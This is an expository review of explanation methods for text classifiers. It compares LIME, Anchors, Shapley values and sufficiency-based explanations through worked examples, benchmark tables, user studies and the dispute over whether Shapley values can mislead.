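A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, but close to a given document it may behave almost like a linear model. The gradient of the output with respect to a word's TF-IDF value then takes the place of the weight. Lopardo and colleagues conjectured that Anchors picks the words with the largest gradient times inverse document frequency. They tested this on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, each about 90% accurate, using the same measure of similarity:

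| Network | Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | All classified as positive | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers | Probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 layers | All classified as positive | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 layers | Probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20 layers | All classified as positive | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20 layers | Probability below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

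The missing values are presumably due to the 20-layer network almost never being that unsure.

This extension is an empirical finding, and no theorem supports it. A linear approximation is reliable only close to the document, but the copies differ greatly from it because they lack about half of the words outside the anchor. Still, the agreement is well above what a random choice of words would give.

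Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. Lopardo and colleagues argue that similarity falls when a model is very confident, and that neural networks are very confident more often than linear models are. But on Yelp and IMDB, all three networks match the theory's prediction better than the logistic regression does, even though the theory was derived for linear models. Ties between valid anchors can't explain this difference.

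When Anchors samples, the code deletes one occurrence of a word at a time, and the effect of one occurrence is the gradient times $v_j$. This makes the result less surprising than the researchers suggest. They expected the gradient times the word's whole TF-IDF value, which includes its multiplicity. The two rankings are identical when every word occurs once, so the restaurant reviews can hardly be used to tell them apart. Only the longer reviews could be, and the table gives the similarity for just one of the two rankings.

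The pattern doesn't depend on the artificial "UNK" tokens, at least for short reviews. The researchers repeated the experiment on 50 restaurant reviews with the 3-layer network, using the language model BERT to fill the gaps with plausible words instead, and the similarity was 0.83. Using BERT took ten times as long and gave longer anchors.

If the conjecture holds more widely, anyone with access to a model's gradients could predict its anchors without a search, which would save a lot of time on large models. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found that Anchors took an average of 513 seconds per text to explain a sentiment classifier built on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They reduced this to 59 seconds by starting each search from a rule found for a similar text, but the anchors became longer (5.4 words on average instead of 4.3). However, the networks in Lopardo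 and colleagues' experiments all take TF-IDF values as input, which ignore word order. A language model reads the words in sequence, so the same word can have a different gradient each time it occurs, and the formula would need at least a separate value for every position.

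## LIME and Anchors compared on the same models

LIME and Anchors both end by highlighting some words of a text, so a user who runs both on one review would expect roughly the same highlights. Lopardo and Garreau tested this on classifiers simple enough that anyone can see which words matter. They ran each method 100 times with its default settings, always on a review that the classifier called positive:

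| The model calls a review positive if | LIME's highest weights | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| it contains "good" | "good" | {good} |
| it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad" | "good", then "not" and "bad" equally | {good} |
| it contains both "very" and "good" | both words equally | both words, but mostly {good} once "very" occurs five times |
| it contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good" | all four words equally | depends on how often "very" occurs |
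| a logistic model with weights of 5 for "good", −1 for "love" and 0 for the rest says so | "good" and "love" | {good} |
| a logistic model with a weight of 10 for "good" and small random weights for the rest says so | "good", with small weights for the rest | {good} |

The methods agree fully only on the one-word rule. In every other row, LIME gives weight to words that Anchors sometimes or always leaves out.

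### One review in numbers

The second row has the same form as the "food" rule that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed, with "good" replacing "food", and "not" and "bad" replacing "about" and "everything". In a long document with a large bandwidth, LIME therefore gives "good" a weight of $1-0.3=0.7$, and "not" and "bad" $0.5-0.3=0.2$ each. The review in the experiment had only seven distinct words. For that length and the default bandwidth, the exact formula gives 0.55 for "good", 0.23 each for "not" and "bad", and 0.03 for each of the other words, so the words rank in the same order.

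If Anchors keeps only "not", the prediction changes when its coin flips delete both "good" and "bad", which happens a quarter of the time.

| Words kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| "food" | 0.625 |
| "not" | 0.75 |
| "bad" | 0.75 |
| "good" | 1 |
| "not", "bad" | 1 |

Both {good} and {not, bad} pass the threshold of 0.95, and Anchors returns {good} because it is shorter.

The anchor is the same for this model as for the one that only checks for "good", so it doesn't show that "not bad" would also have been enough. LIME's weights differ between the two models, but they don't show that "not" and "bad" only have an effect together. They also understate the pair's effect. LIME's linear fit has an intercept of about 0.03, so for a long review with "not" and "bad" but without "good" it predicts $0.03+0.2+0.2=0.43$ (or about 0.52 with the default bandwidth), while the model outputs 1.

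### Two rules and a repeated word

In the fourth row, either of two pairs of words is enough. The paper's formula multiplies the two conditions, which would require all four words, but the experiment uses "or". By the same calculation as before, each word's LIME weight is 0.5 from its own pair minus 0.2 for the overlap between the pairs, or 0.3. Repeating a word doesn't change its weight.

The output of Anchors did change as Lopardo and Garreau added more copies of "very":

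| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of {good} | Anchors returned over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | {not, bad} and {very, good}, about equally often |
| 2 | 0.813 | {very, good} |
| 4 | 0.953 | a mixture of {good}, {good, not} and {good, very} |
| 5 | 0.977 | mostly {good} |

The precisions, which follow from the sampling rule, explain most of this pattern. When every word occurs once, the four words are interchangeable and chance decides between the pairs. With two copies of "very", {not, bad} still has a precision of 1 and is just as short as {very, good}. But the published code builds its anchors word by word, and "good" is now the best first word, with a precision of 0.81 against 0.69 for "not" or "bad". With four copies, {good} exceeds the threshold by only 0.003, which is too little for the code to detect reliably from samples.

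The anchor {good, not} is the strangest of these results because it combines half of one rule with half of the other. Its precision is 0.97, because a copy that keeps "good" and "not" stays positive if it also keeps "bad" or at least one "very". A reader would probably conclude that the model has a rule combining "good" and "not", but it has no such rule.

### Probabilities and labels

On the sparse logistic model, LIME's explanation includes "love", which counts against a positive prediction, while Anchors returns only "good". Lopardo and Garreau call this anchor the expected result, since "good" is the only word that really matters for the positive label, but they conclude from the logistic models that LIME captures more information.

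Part of the difference arises because LIME fits the probability of the positive class, while Anchors only checks whether the label stays the same. Suppose the model's constant term is zero and the two words are about equally rare. A review is then positive exactly when it contains "good". Removing "love" raises the probability but can never change the label. If LIME received only the labels, it would be explaining the one-word rule from the first row, and "love" would get a weight of zero. Users need the information about "love" if they care how close a prediction was to flipping, but not if they only act on the label.

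### The ℓ-index

To compare the methods on many reviews at once, Lopardo and Garreau proposed a score called the *ℓ-index*. It applies to logistic models, where they take the contribution of word $j$ to be its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, $\lambda_j\varphi(z)_j$. For a review $z$, let $\Lambda_N(z)$ be the $N$ words with the largest contributions and $E_N(z)$ the top $N$ words according to the explainer. The ℓ-index is the average Jaccard similarity $J$ of these sets over a test corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

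$$\ell_E=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{C}}J\bigl(E_N(z),\Lambda_N(z)\bigr).$$

An anchor has no fixed length, so for each review they set $N$ to the number of words in the anchor and cut LIME's list to the same length. The table gives means and standard deviations:

| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, ℓ-index | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.94 ± 0.23 |
| Anchors, ℓ-index | 0.67 ± 0.44 | 0.29 ± 0.43 | 0.22 ± 0.35 |
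| LIME, seconds | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.73 ± 0.44 |
| Anchors, seconds | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 3.83 ± 13.95 | 33.87 ± 165.08 |

They conclude that LIME is better at identifying the most important words and needs less computation. The claim about computation holds for the longer reviews, but the two methods take about the same time on the short restaurant reviews. The very large spread in running times on IMDB suggests that Anchors took many minutes on a minority of reviews.

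Most of the Anchors scores must have been close to 0 or 1, because their standard deviations are close to the largest possible. Scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which they reach only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. For Anchors, these limits are 0.47, 0.45 and 0.41, and the reported values are 0.44, 0.43 and 0.35. Scores would cluster this way if most anchors consisted of a single word. In that case, the ℓ-index mainly tests whether the explainer's top word is also the model's top word, and LIME's 0.95 is little evidence of how well it ranks the fifth or tenth word in a review.

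### What a high ℓ-index rewards

The ℓ-index ranks words by the same quantity that LIME estimates for a linear model, up to a constant factor, so with enough samples the two rankings should agree. A score near 1 for LIME confirms that the default number of samples is enough to find the top words, and that the S-shaped curve between the linear score and the probability has little effect on the ranking. But the index could have favoured Anchors only if LIME had failed to recover this ranking.

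Even when Anchors works perfectly, it selects words by coefficient times rarity ($\lambda_jv_j$), regardless of how often they occur in a document, whereas the ℓ-index ranks them by total contribution. Suppose "great" occurs once in a review and adds 1 to the score, while "nice" occurs three times and adds 0.5 each time. The ℓ-index ranks "nice" first because it contributes more in total (1.5 against 1), but keeping one "great" protects the prediction better than keeping one "nice". If Anchors returns {great}, it scores zero on the ℓ-index even though it has found the better anchor.

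This difference in order explains only a small part of the gap. When Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors with the $\lambda_jv_j$ order instead, the average similarity was 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the ℓ-index, a difference that could also come from using other trained models or test reviews. Leaving out the confident predictions raised the average similarity by a further 0.13 to 0.45.

The likely reason is that confident predictions have many equally short anchors. If ten one-word anchors all satisfy the definition and the code picks one at random, it finds the top contributor a tenth of the time, so the expected score is 0.1. A low ℓ-index on long reviews therefore mostly reflects the number of valid anchors.

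One could just as easily design a score that favours Anchors, by testing whether an explainer's top words keep the prediction unchanged with a probability of at least 0.95. In the model with two pairs, with each word occurring once, LIME gives all four words the same weight, so sampling noise decides which two rank highest. Only two of the six possible pairs complete a rule. Each of the other four, such as "not" and "good", has a precision of 0.75. LIME's top two words would therefore fail this test about two thirds of the time, while Anchors would pass it apart from sampling errors.

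The claim that "LIME performs better" is therefore true of one task, listing the words that contribute most to a linear score. Lopardo and Garreau say that an anchor is a minimal set of words that is sufficient with high probability, and that it need not consist of the most important words. Their numbers are a good reason not to read an anchor as a list of top contributors, but they don't show that LIME is more faithful to the model. The stronger evidence against Anchors comes from the simple rules, where it drops a required word because the word is repeated and combines halves of two rules in one anchor. Those results are misleading even for a reader who knows what an anchor is supposed to mean.

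### Students predicting the model

A user study can test which explanations help people predict the model, without choosing between contributions and sufficient words. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 26 students. Two tasks used tabular data, with models that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. The students saw ten predictions, then one explanation and later a second, and at each stage they predicted the model's output for ten unseen cases. In two other tasks, they predicted how a model would answer questions about an image, choosing from five answers. The researchers told them to answer only if very confident, and otherwise to select "I don't know".

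The last two columns below estimate how often the students would have been right overall if they had guessed at random instead of selecting "I don't know". These estimates are not from the paper.

| Task and explanations seen | Answered: LIME | Answered: Anchors | Right when answered: LIME | Right when answered: Anchors | Right with guesses: LIME | Right with guesses: Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
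| Income, one | 89% | 43% | 68% | 100% | 66% | 72% |
| Income, two | 79% | 62% | 90% | 87% | 81% | 73% |
| Re-arrest, one | 55% | 25% | 98% | 98% | 77% | 62% |
| Re-arrest, two | 63% | 45% | 73% | 96% | 64% | 71% |
| First image, one | 72% | 32% | 58% | 93% | 47% | 43% |
| Second image, one | 54% | 27% | 76% | 99% | 51% | 42% |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that anchors give users a more precise understanding with less effort. The students were faster with anchors in all six conditions. On the income task with one explanation, for example, they took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME. When they answered, they were also right far more often with anchors in four conditions, and nearly equally often with both methods in the other two. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

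But students with anchors answered much less often. If random guesses replace the missing answers, LIME does better in four of the six conditions. These estimates are rough because people can often do better than random guessing, but they show how much the result depends on treating "I don't know" as harmless. That is reasonable if a wrong prediction has serious consequences and someone else can handle the unclear cases, but less so if the user has to decide every case.

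A simulation in the same paper shows a similar trade-off. On three tabular datasets with three models each, simulated users who applied a LIME explanation to every case were right 66 to 81% of the time. Those who followed an anchor were right 93 to 100% of the time, but each anchor applied to only 1 to 29% of cases. When the LIME users could skip enough uncertain cases to match the anchor users' precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine combinations. Real users couldn't copy this strategy, because the researchers used the test data to choose the cut-off for skipping cases.

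### A stricter test with forced answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised this design because the option not to answer favours explanations that apply to very few cases. They also objected that participants could succeed by guessing the true label, since a good model usually predicts it. The earlier results are consistent with the second concern, because students who had seen no explanations were right on 83% of the re-arrest predictions they chose to make.

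In their own study, Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case and balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. They tested LIME, Anchors and three other methods with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 usable responses. One dataset contained short excerpts from film reviews and the other was the income data that Ribeiro and colleagues had used. There were two kinds of test:

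- *Forward simulation.* Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again.
- *Counterfactual simulation.* Participants saw a case with the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original case.

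Because each participant answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations, the change in accuracy measures what the explanations added. The table gives this change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Accuracy before | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income data, both tests | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Film reviews, both tests | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
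| Forward simulation, both datasets | 69.7% | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Counterfactual simulation, both datasets | 63.1% | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

LIME's improvement on the income data is the only one here that is statistically significant ($p=0.014$). Hase and Bansal report that LIME helps with tabular data and that Anchors has no definite effect. This is weak evidence that LIME is better than Anchors, because the two improvements differ by 6 points and the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points if the estimates are independent. The study also tested five methods on two datasets, and a $p$-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a standard correction for ten tests. Each combination of method and dataset had only about four participants, and Hase and Bansal advise caution because the confidence intervals are wide.

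On text, neither method clearly improved people's predictions, so LIME's large lead on the ℓ-index did not translate into a visible advantage there. However, the model here was a neural network that reads words in order, not a logistic regression.

One of the edited reviews shows why both methods can fail. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words flipped the prediction to negative. The anchor applies only to text containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the edited review. LIME listed five words, including the three that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, so its explanation did not indicate that the edits would matter. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted the flip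 after seeing an explanation from one of the five methods.

Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME received 4.8 on text and 5.4 on the income data, while Anchors received 3.9 and 5.0. Respondents in the earlier poll had preferred Anchors. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted better with explanations they rated highly, so both the ratings and the poll are little evidence of which method is more useful.

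### Later evidence

The later paper *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* reports a survey in which people found logical rules more useful and user-friendly than LIME's scores. Those rules came from a neural network designed to produce them, so the survey supports rules as a format but doesn't test Anchors. It also measured opinions, which the ratings above suggest are a poor guide to what people can predict.

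*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human participants with a machine-learning model trained to predict another model's output from a case and its explanation. This artificial user was right 94.2% of the time with LIME and 89.2% with Anchors after 16 training examples, and 100% and 93.7% after 1,000. The paper quotes results from Hase and Bansal, whose participants also did better with LIME (81.9%) than with Anchors (75.8%), and presents the matching order as corroboration.

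However, the artificial user had an easier task because it received an explanation of the case it had to predict. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal kept explained cases and test cases separate because a LIME explanation can reveal the answer. Its weights and intercept add up to an estimate of the model's output, so an artificial user that learns to add them can reach 100% without learning anything about how the model treats other cases.

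## Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets: two correct answers for one model

LIME and Anchors often highlight different words because LIME measures contributions, while Anchors looks for words that are enough to keep the prediction the same. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) argues that knowing the model completely doesn't always settle such a disagreement, because one prediction can have more than one correct explanation. The paper compares Shapley values with *minimal sufficient subsets*, which are sets of features that yield the prediction by themselves and from which no feature can be dropped. It counts Anchors among the explainers that look for such subsets.

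### Two film reviews

Their model gives a film review a sentiment score and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the review contains "very good", return 0.9.
2. If it contains "nice", return 0.7.
3. If it contains "good", return 0.6.
4. Otherwise, return 0.

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. With only "nice" it would still score 0.7, and with only "good" it would score 0.6. "Nice" therefore adds 0.7 if it comes first and $0.7-0.6=0.1$ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The only minimal sufficient subset is {nice}.

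Both answers are defensible. The model returned 0.7 because the input contains "nice", and it never ran the line about "good". But if someone deleted "nice", the score would fall only to 0.6, because the input also contains "good".

The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9. There are six orders in which the three words can appear, and each word adds the following:

| Order | "very" | "good" | "nice" |
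|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.12** | **0.42** | **0.37** |

"Nice" gets three times as much credit as "very". The minimal sufficient subset is {very, good}, which includes "very" and leaves out "nice".

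Camburu and colleagues trace the difference to the origin of Shapley values, which were meant to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. A player's share depends on what it would have achieved in every smaller team, so Shapley values describe the model's average behaviour on reduced versions of the review. A minimal sufficient subset includes only the players that matter in the full team. The two coincide for many inputs, such as "The movie was good", where both single out "good". Camburu and colleagues suspect that this has kept people from noticing that the two types of explanation differ.

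### What each type of explanation misses

The Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" don't show whether the model needed both words. A model that returns 0.7 for the two words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone does need both, yet its Shapley values are the same, $(0.1+0.7)/2=0.4$ for "nice" and $(0+0.6)/2=0.3$ for "good". The two models differ in their minimal sufficient subset, which is {nice} for the original and {nice, good} for the other.

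The remaining examples use models that score beer reviews. Each sentiment word has a value: 1 for "amazing", 0.6 for "good" and "refreshing", −0.3 for "peculiar", −0.6 for "bad" and −1 for "horrible". Each sentiment word applies to the nearest word for taste, smell or appearance. When several apply to the same aspect, the models use only the strongest value if the signs match and add the values if they differ.

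One model adds the scores for all aspects and caps the total at 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the smell and taste scores cancel, and the total is $1+0.6-0.6=1$. Neither explanation describes this prediction well. The minimal sufficient subset is {amazing, appearance}, which omits the good smell and bad taste that the model also counted. The Shapley values include those words, but "good" gets 0.40 and "bad" gets −0.23, so the cancellation isn't visible. They also give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model treats the two aspects alike.

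**Words that change their role after a deletion.** Another model scores only the smell, and gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar". The minimal sufficient subset is {peculiar, smell}, as one would hope. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". The value for "Tastes" is twice as large in magnitude as the value for "peculiar" because the calculation includes versions of the review without "Tastes". Without that word, the nearest aspect to "horrible" is the smell, and the score drops to −1.

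According to the paper, replacing "horrible" with "amazing" changes the Shapley value of "Tastes" from 0.26 to 0.02, but the paper's own rules give −0.33 rather than 0.02. Either way, changing a word about the taste has a large effect on the explanation of a model that scores only the smell.

Minimal sufficient subsets can have the same problem. A model that scores only the taste gives "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" a score of 1. (The paper prints 0.6, but its Shapley values add up to 1.) Keeping only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also gives 1, because the second "amazing" then applies to the taste. So that pair is a minimal sufficient subset too, although the model used the first "amazing" in the full text. The Shapley values are more helpful here, giving 0.42 to the first "amazing" and 0.08 to the second.

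For "Tastes good, refreshing", the taste model returns 0.6, and either {Tastes, good} or {Tastes, refreshing} is sufficient for this output. Many explainers return only one such set, so a user may conclude that the other adjective played no part. An explainer called SIS can return several sets, but they can't share features. Both sets here contain "Tastes", so SIS would return only one of them. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective, which doesn't show whether one adjective is enough or both are needed.

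Camburu and colleagues suggest giving users both types of explanation. In the first film review, the subset {nice} shows that "nice" was enough for the prediction, and the Shapley value of 0.3 for "good" shows that the model also responds to "good" when "nice" is missing.

### The smaller of two numbers

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients, had already found a case with two reasonable answers. The model returns the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$. For the input $(1,3)$ and the reference input $(0,0)$, the output to be explained is 1.

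Integrated gradients follow the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. After the start, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so only a small change in $x_1$ affects the output. $x_1$ therefore gets the full 1, and $x_2$ gets 0. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be raised. In either order, raising the first feature leaves the minimum at 0 and raising the second brings it to 1, so each feature gets 0.5.

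Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between these answers subjective. Camburu and colleagues cite the case as the only earlier hint of their point that they know of. It doesn't quite match their division, however, because setting either number to 0 changes the output, which makes $\{x_1,x_2\}$ the minimal sufficient subset. Integrated gradients credit the number that limits the output, whereas the other two methods also count $x_2$, because the output would be 0 without it. So two methods can disagree about a very simple function even when their attributions add up to the same total.

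Lundberg and Lee had used a similar function to support Shapley values. They told 52 participants a story about three people who earn money according to the highest of their scores, which were 5, 4 and 0. Participants most often divided the money as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. But a story about sharing money prompts people to think about fairness, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would want from an explanation of a diagnosis.

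### Benchmarks with one list of true features

Having two correct answers also affects tests on synthetic data. Camburu and colleagues point to the papers that introduced L2X and INVASE, two explainers that look for sufficient subsets. Both papers compared these explainers with Shapley explainers on synthetic data, using a single list of true features. The datasets happened to be compatible with both types of explanation, but neither paper mentioned that a fair comparison required this.

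Otherwise, a benchmark can penalize a correct explainer, as the second film review shows. If the benchmark lists "very" and "good" as the true features, an explainer that computes Shapley values perfectly gets only one of its top two words right, because they are "good" and "nice". If the benchmark lists those two words instead, a perfect search for sufficient subsets gets only one right. The choice of list determines which method scores higher, even though both explainers are correct. The ℓ-index, on which LIME beat Anchors, has the same problem.

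A benchmark that included only inputs on which both types of explanation agree would be fair, and it would still expose explainers that fail to compute what they are supposed to. But it couldn't help anyone choose between the two types, because the choice matters only for the inputs it leaves out. With a separate list for each type, researchers could use all the inputs.

### A feature that no sufficient subset needs

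Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva reject the idea that both answers are correct. In their view, the usual definition of Shapley values for explanations is flawed, and even exact values can mislead. They first argued this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and later in a journal article, *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024).

They start from a strict form of sufficiency, the *abductive explanation*, which is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Camburu and colleagues use a weaker test, checking only what happens when all the other features are missing. In the beer review with the cancellation, "amazing" and "appearance" alone give a score of 1, but the score falls to 0.4 if "bad taste" is present and "good smell" is absent. The strict definition therefore requires {amazing,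 appearance, good, smell}.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. If a set of changes flips the prediction, the changes to irrelevant features can be left out.

The smallest example comes from *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). A model has two features, each 0 or 1:

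| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the input $(1,1)$, the output is 3. The output is 3 exactly when $x_1=1$, so the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$, which makes $x_2$ irrelevant.

For the Shapley values, let all four inputs be equally likely. The expected output is 2.5 with neither feature known, 3 with only $x_1$ known, 3.5 with only $x_2$ known, and 3 with both known. This gives

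$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(3-2.5)+(3-3.5)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(3.5-2.5)+(3-3)\bigr]=0.5.$$

The Shapley values assign all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to $x_1$, even though $x_1$ determines the output. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 0.5 when it is learned first and lowers it by 0.5 when it is learned second, so the average contribution of $x_1$ is zero.

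An exact zero requires carefully chosen outputs, but the ranking doesn't. If we replace the 4 in the table with any number between 3 and 6, $x_2$ still has the larger Shapley value in magnitude.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article by the same researchers in *Communications of the ACM*, tells a story about a similar model. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. For honours students the prediction is always 1. For other students it is 0, unless they study arts. The article compares two decision trees that differ only in their predictions for arts students without honours. The first predicts 4 for those from non-urban households and 7 for those from urban ones, and the second predicts 2 and 3. The Shapley values for an urban honours student in the sciences are:

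| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Both trees predict 1 for this student for the same reason, but honours status has no importance in one tree and the most importance in the other, because the trees make different predictions for people who are neither honours students nor scientists.

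### How common the mismatch is

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an early version of the article, checked every function of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output, apart from the two constant ones. That makes 65,534 functions with 16 inputs each. They report the share of functions that have a mismatch on at least one input. Their totals also give an upper limit on the share of inputs affected:

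| Mismatch | Functions | Inputs (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

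The comparison uses absolute Shapley values. Irrelevant features commonly have nonzero values, but the most striking reversals occur on very few inputs. Nearly all of these functions are arbitrary truth tables, so the percentages don't measure how often a trained model would behave this way.

Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that such functions exist for larger numbers of features. For example, for every even number of features from four upwards, there is a function on which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one gets zero. But their proof sets only a very low minimum on how many there are. With four features it guarantees two, whereas the full count found 2,592.

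### Does a mismatch make Shapley values wrong?

The best reply to these results is that they use "irrelevant" in a narrow sense. In the two-feature model, $x_2$ can't change the output when $x_1=1$, but it changes it by 4 when $x_1=0$. Someone who knows only that $x_2=1$ should expect an output of 3.5 instead of 2.5, and the Shapley value of 0.5 correctly reflects this.

The values for the college student make sense in the same way. The first tree's average prediction is about 1.42, so this student's prediction of 1 is 0.42 below average. Arts students raise the average, so the Shapley values attribute most of the difference to the student not being one. This explains why the prediction is below average, but it is a poor answer to someone who asks what fixed the prediction at 1.

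Marques-Silva and Huang reply that advocates of Shapley values promised more. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who say that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. This is a fair criticism of how people describe Shapley values, since most readers would say that $x_2$ had no influence on the output of 3. But the mathematical property behind the promise is weaker, covering only features that never change the expected output, whichever other features are known. Since $x_2$ does change it, the example doesn't violate the property.

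Much of the dispute is about definitions. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, call Shapley values misleading whenever an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value or a relevant feature has a value of zero. Under that definition, the 0.3 for "good" in the first film review is misleading, whereas Camburu and colleagues accept it as part of a correct explanation. The theorems show that measuring contribution and measuring sufficiency can give different results for any number of features, but not that an explanation should measure sufficiency.

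The mismatch also occurs in models without abrupt jumps between a few outputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a continuous model of two real-valued features, whose output can change only at a limited rate. At the input $(1,1)$, changing the second feature alone never changes the output, while changing the first does. Yet the first feature gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, and the second gets a positive one.

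They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries published in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that the main conclusions of the many publications built on SHAP should be reassessed. They are right about popularity, but the call for reassessment is too broad. Studies that concluded from a value near zero that a feature played no part in a prediction do need to be reassessed, but these results don't affect studies that used Shapley values to show how features move a prediction away from the average.

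### Changing what the Shapley values are computed from

Létoffé and colleagues blame the function $v(S)$ used in the Shapley formula, not the formula itself. This function is usually the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. They propose several replacements for it.

The mildest change replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the output for the input being explained and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, the outputs 0 and 4 then both count as 0, and the Shapley values become 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The replacement also makes sense if 0, 3 and 4 are only class labels, since averaging labels is meaningless. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, which never happened with the replacement.

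But the change makes no real difference if the model's output is already yes or no. One function in the early version of Marques-Silva and Huang's paper returns 1 only if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of three other features is 1. For an input of all zeros, the output is 0. The other three features guarantee this whatever the value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 0.17 and theirs are −0.12 each. The change only reverses the signs of these values.

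Létoffé and colleagues therefore also propose a stricter function:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature's Shapley value is then the share of orders in which its arrival completes a sufficient set. Political scientists use the same calculation, under the name Shapley–Shubik index, to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With this function, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The results for the earlier examples are:

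| Example | Features | Usual Shapley values | Values from $v_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First film review | nice, good | 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Second film review | very, good, nice | 0.12, 0.42, 0.37 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| "Tastes good, refreshing" | Tastes, good, refreshing | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Two-feature model | $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

In the beer review, both adjectives get credit, which is an advantage over an explainer that returns a single subset. But the new values no longer show that "nice" would have kept the second film review at 0.7. They are also never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against a prediction. The proposal applies Shapley's formula to sufficiency, so someone who wants to know about contributions still needs the usual values.

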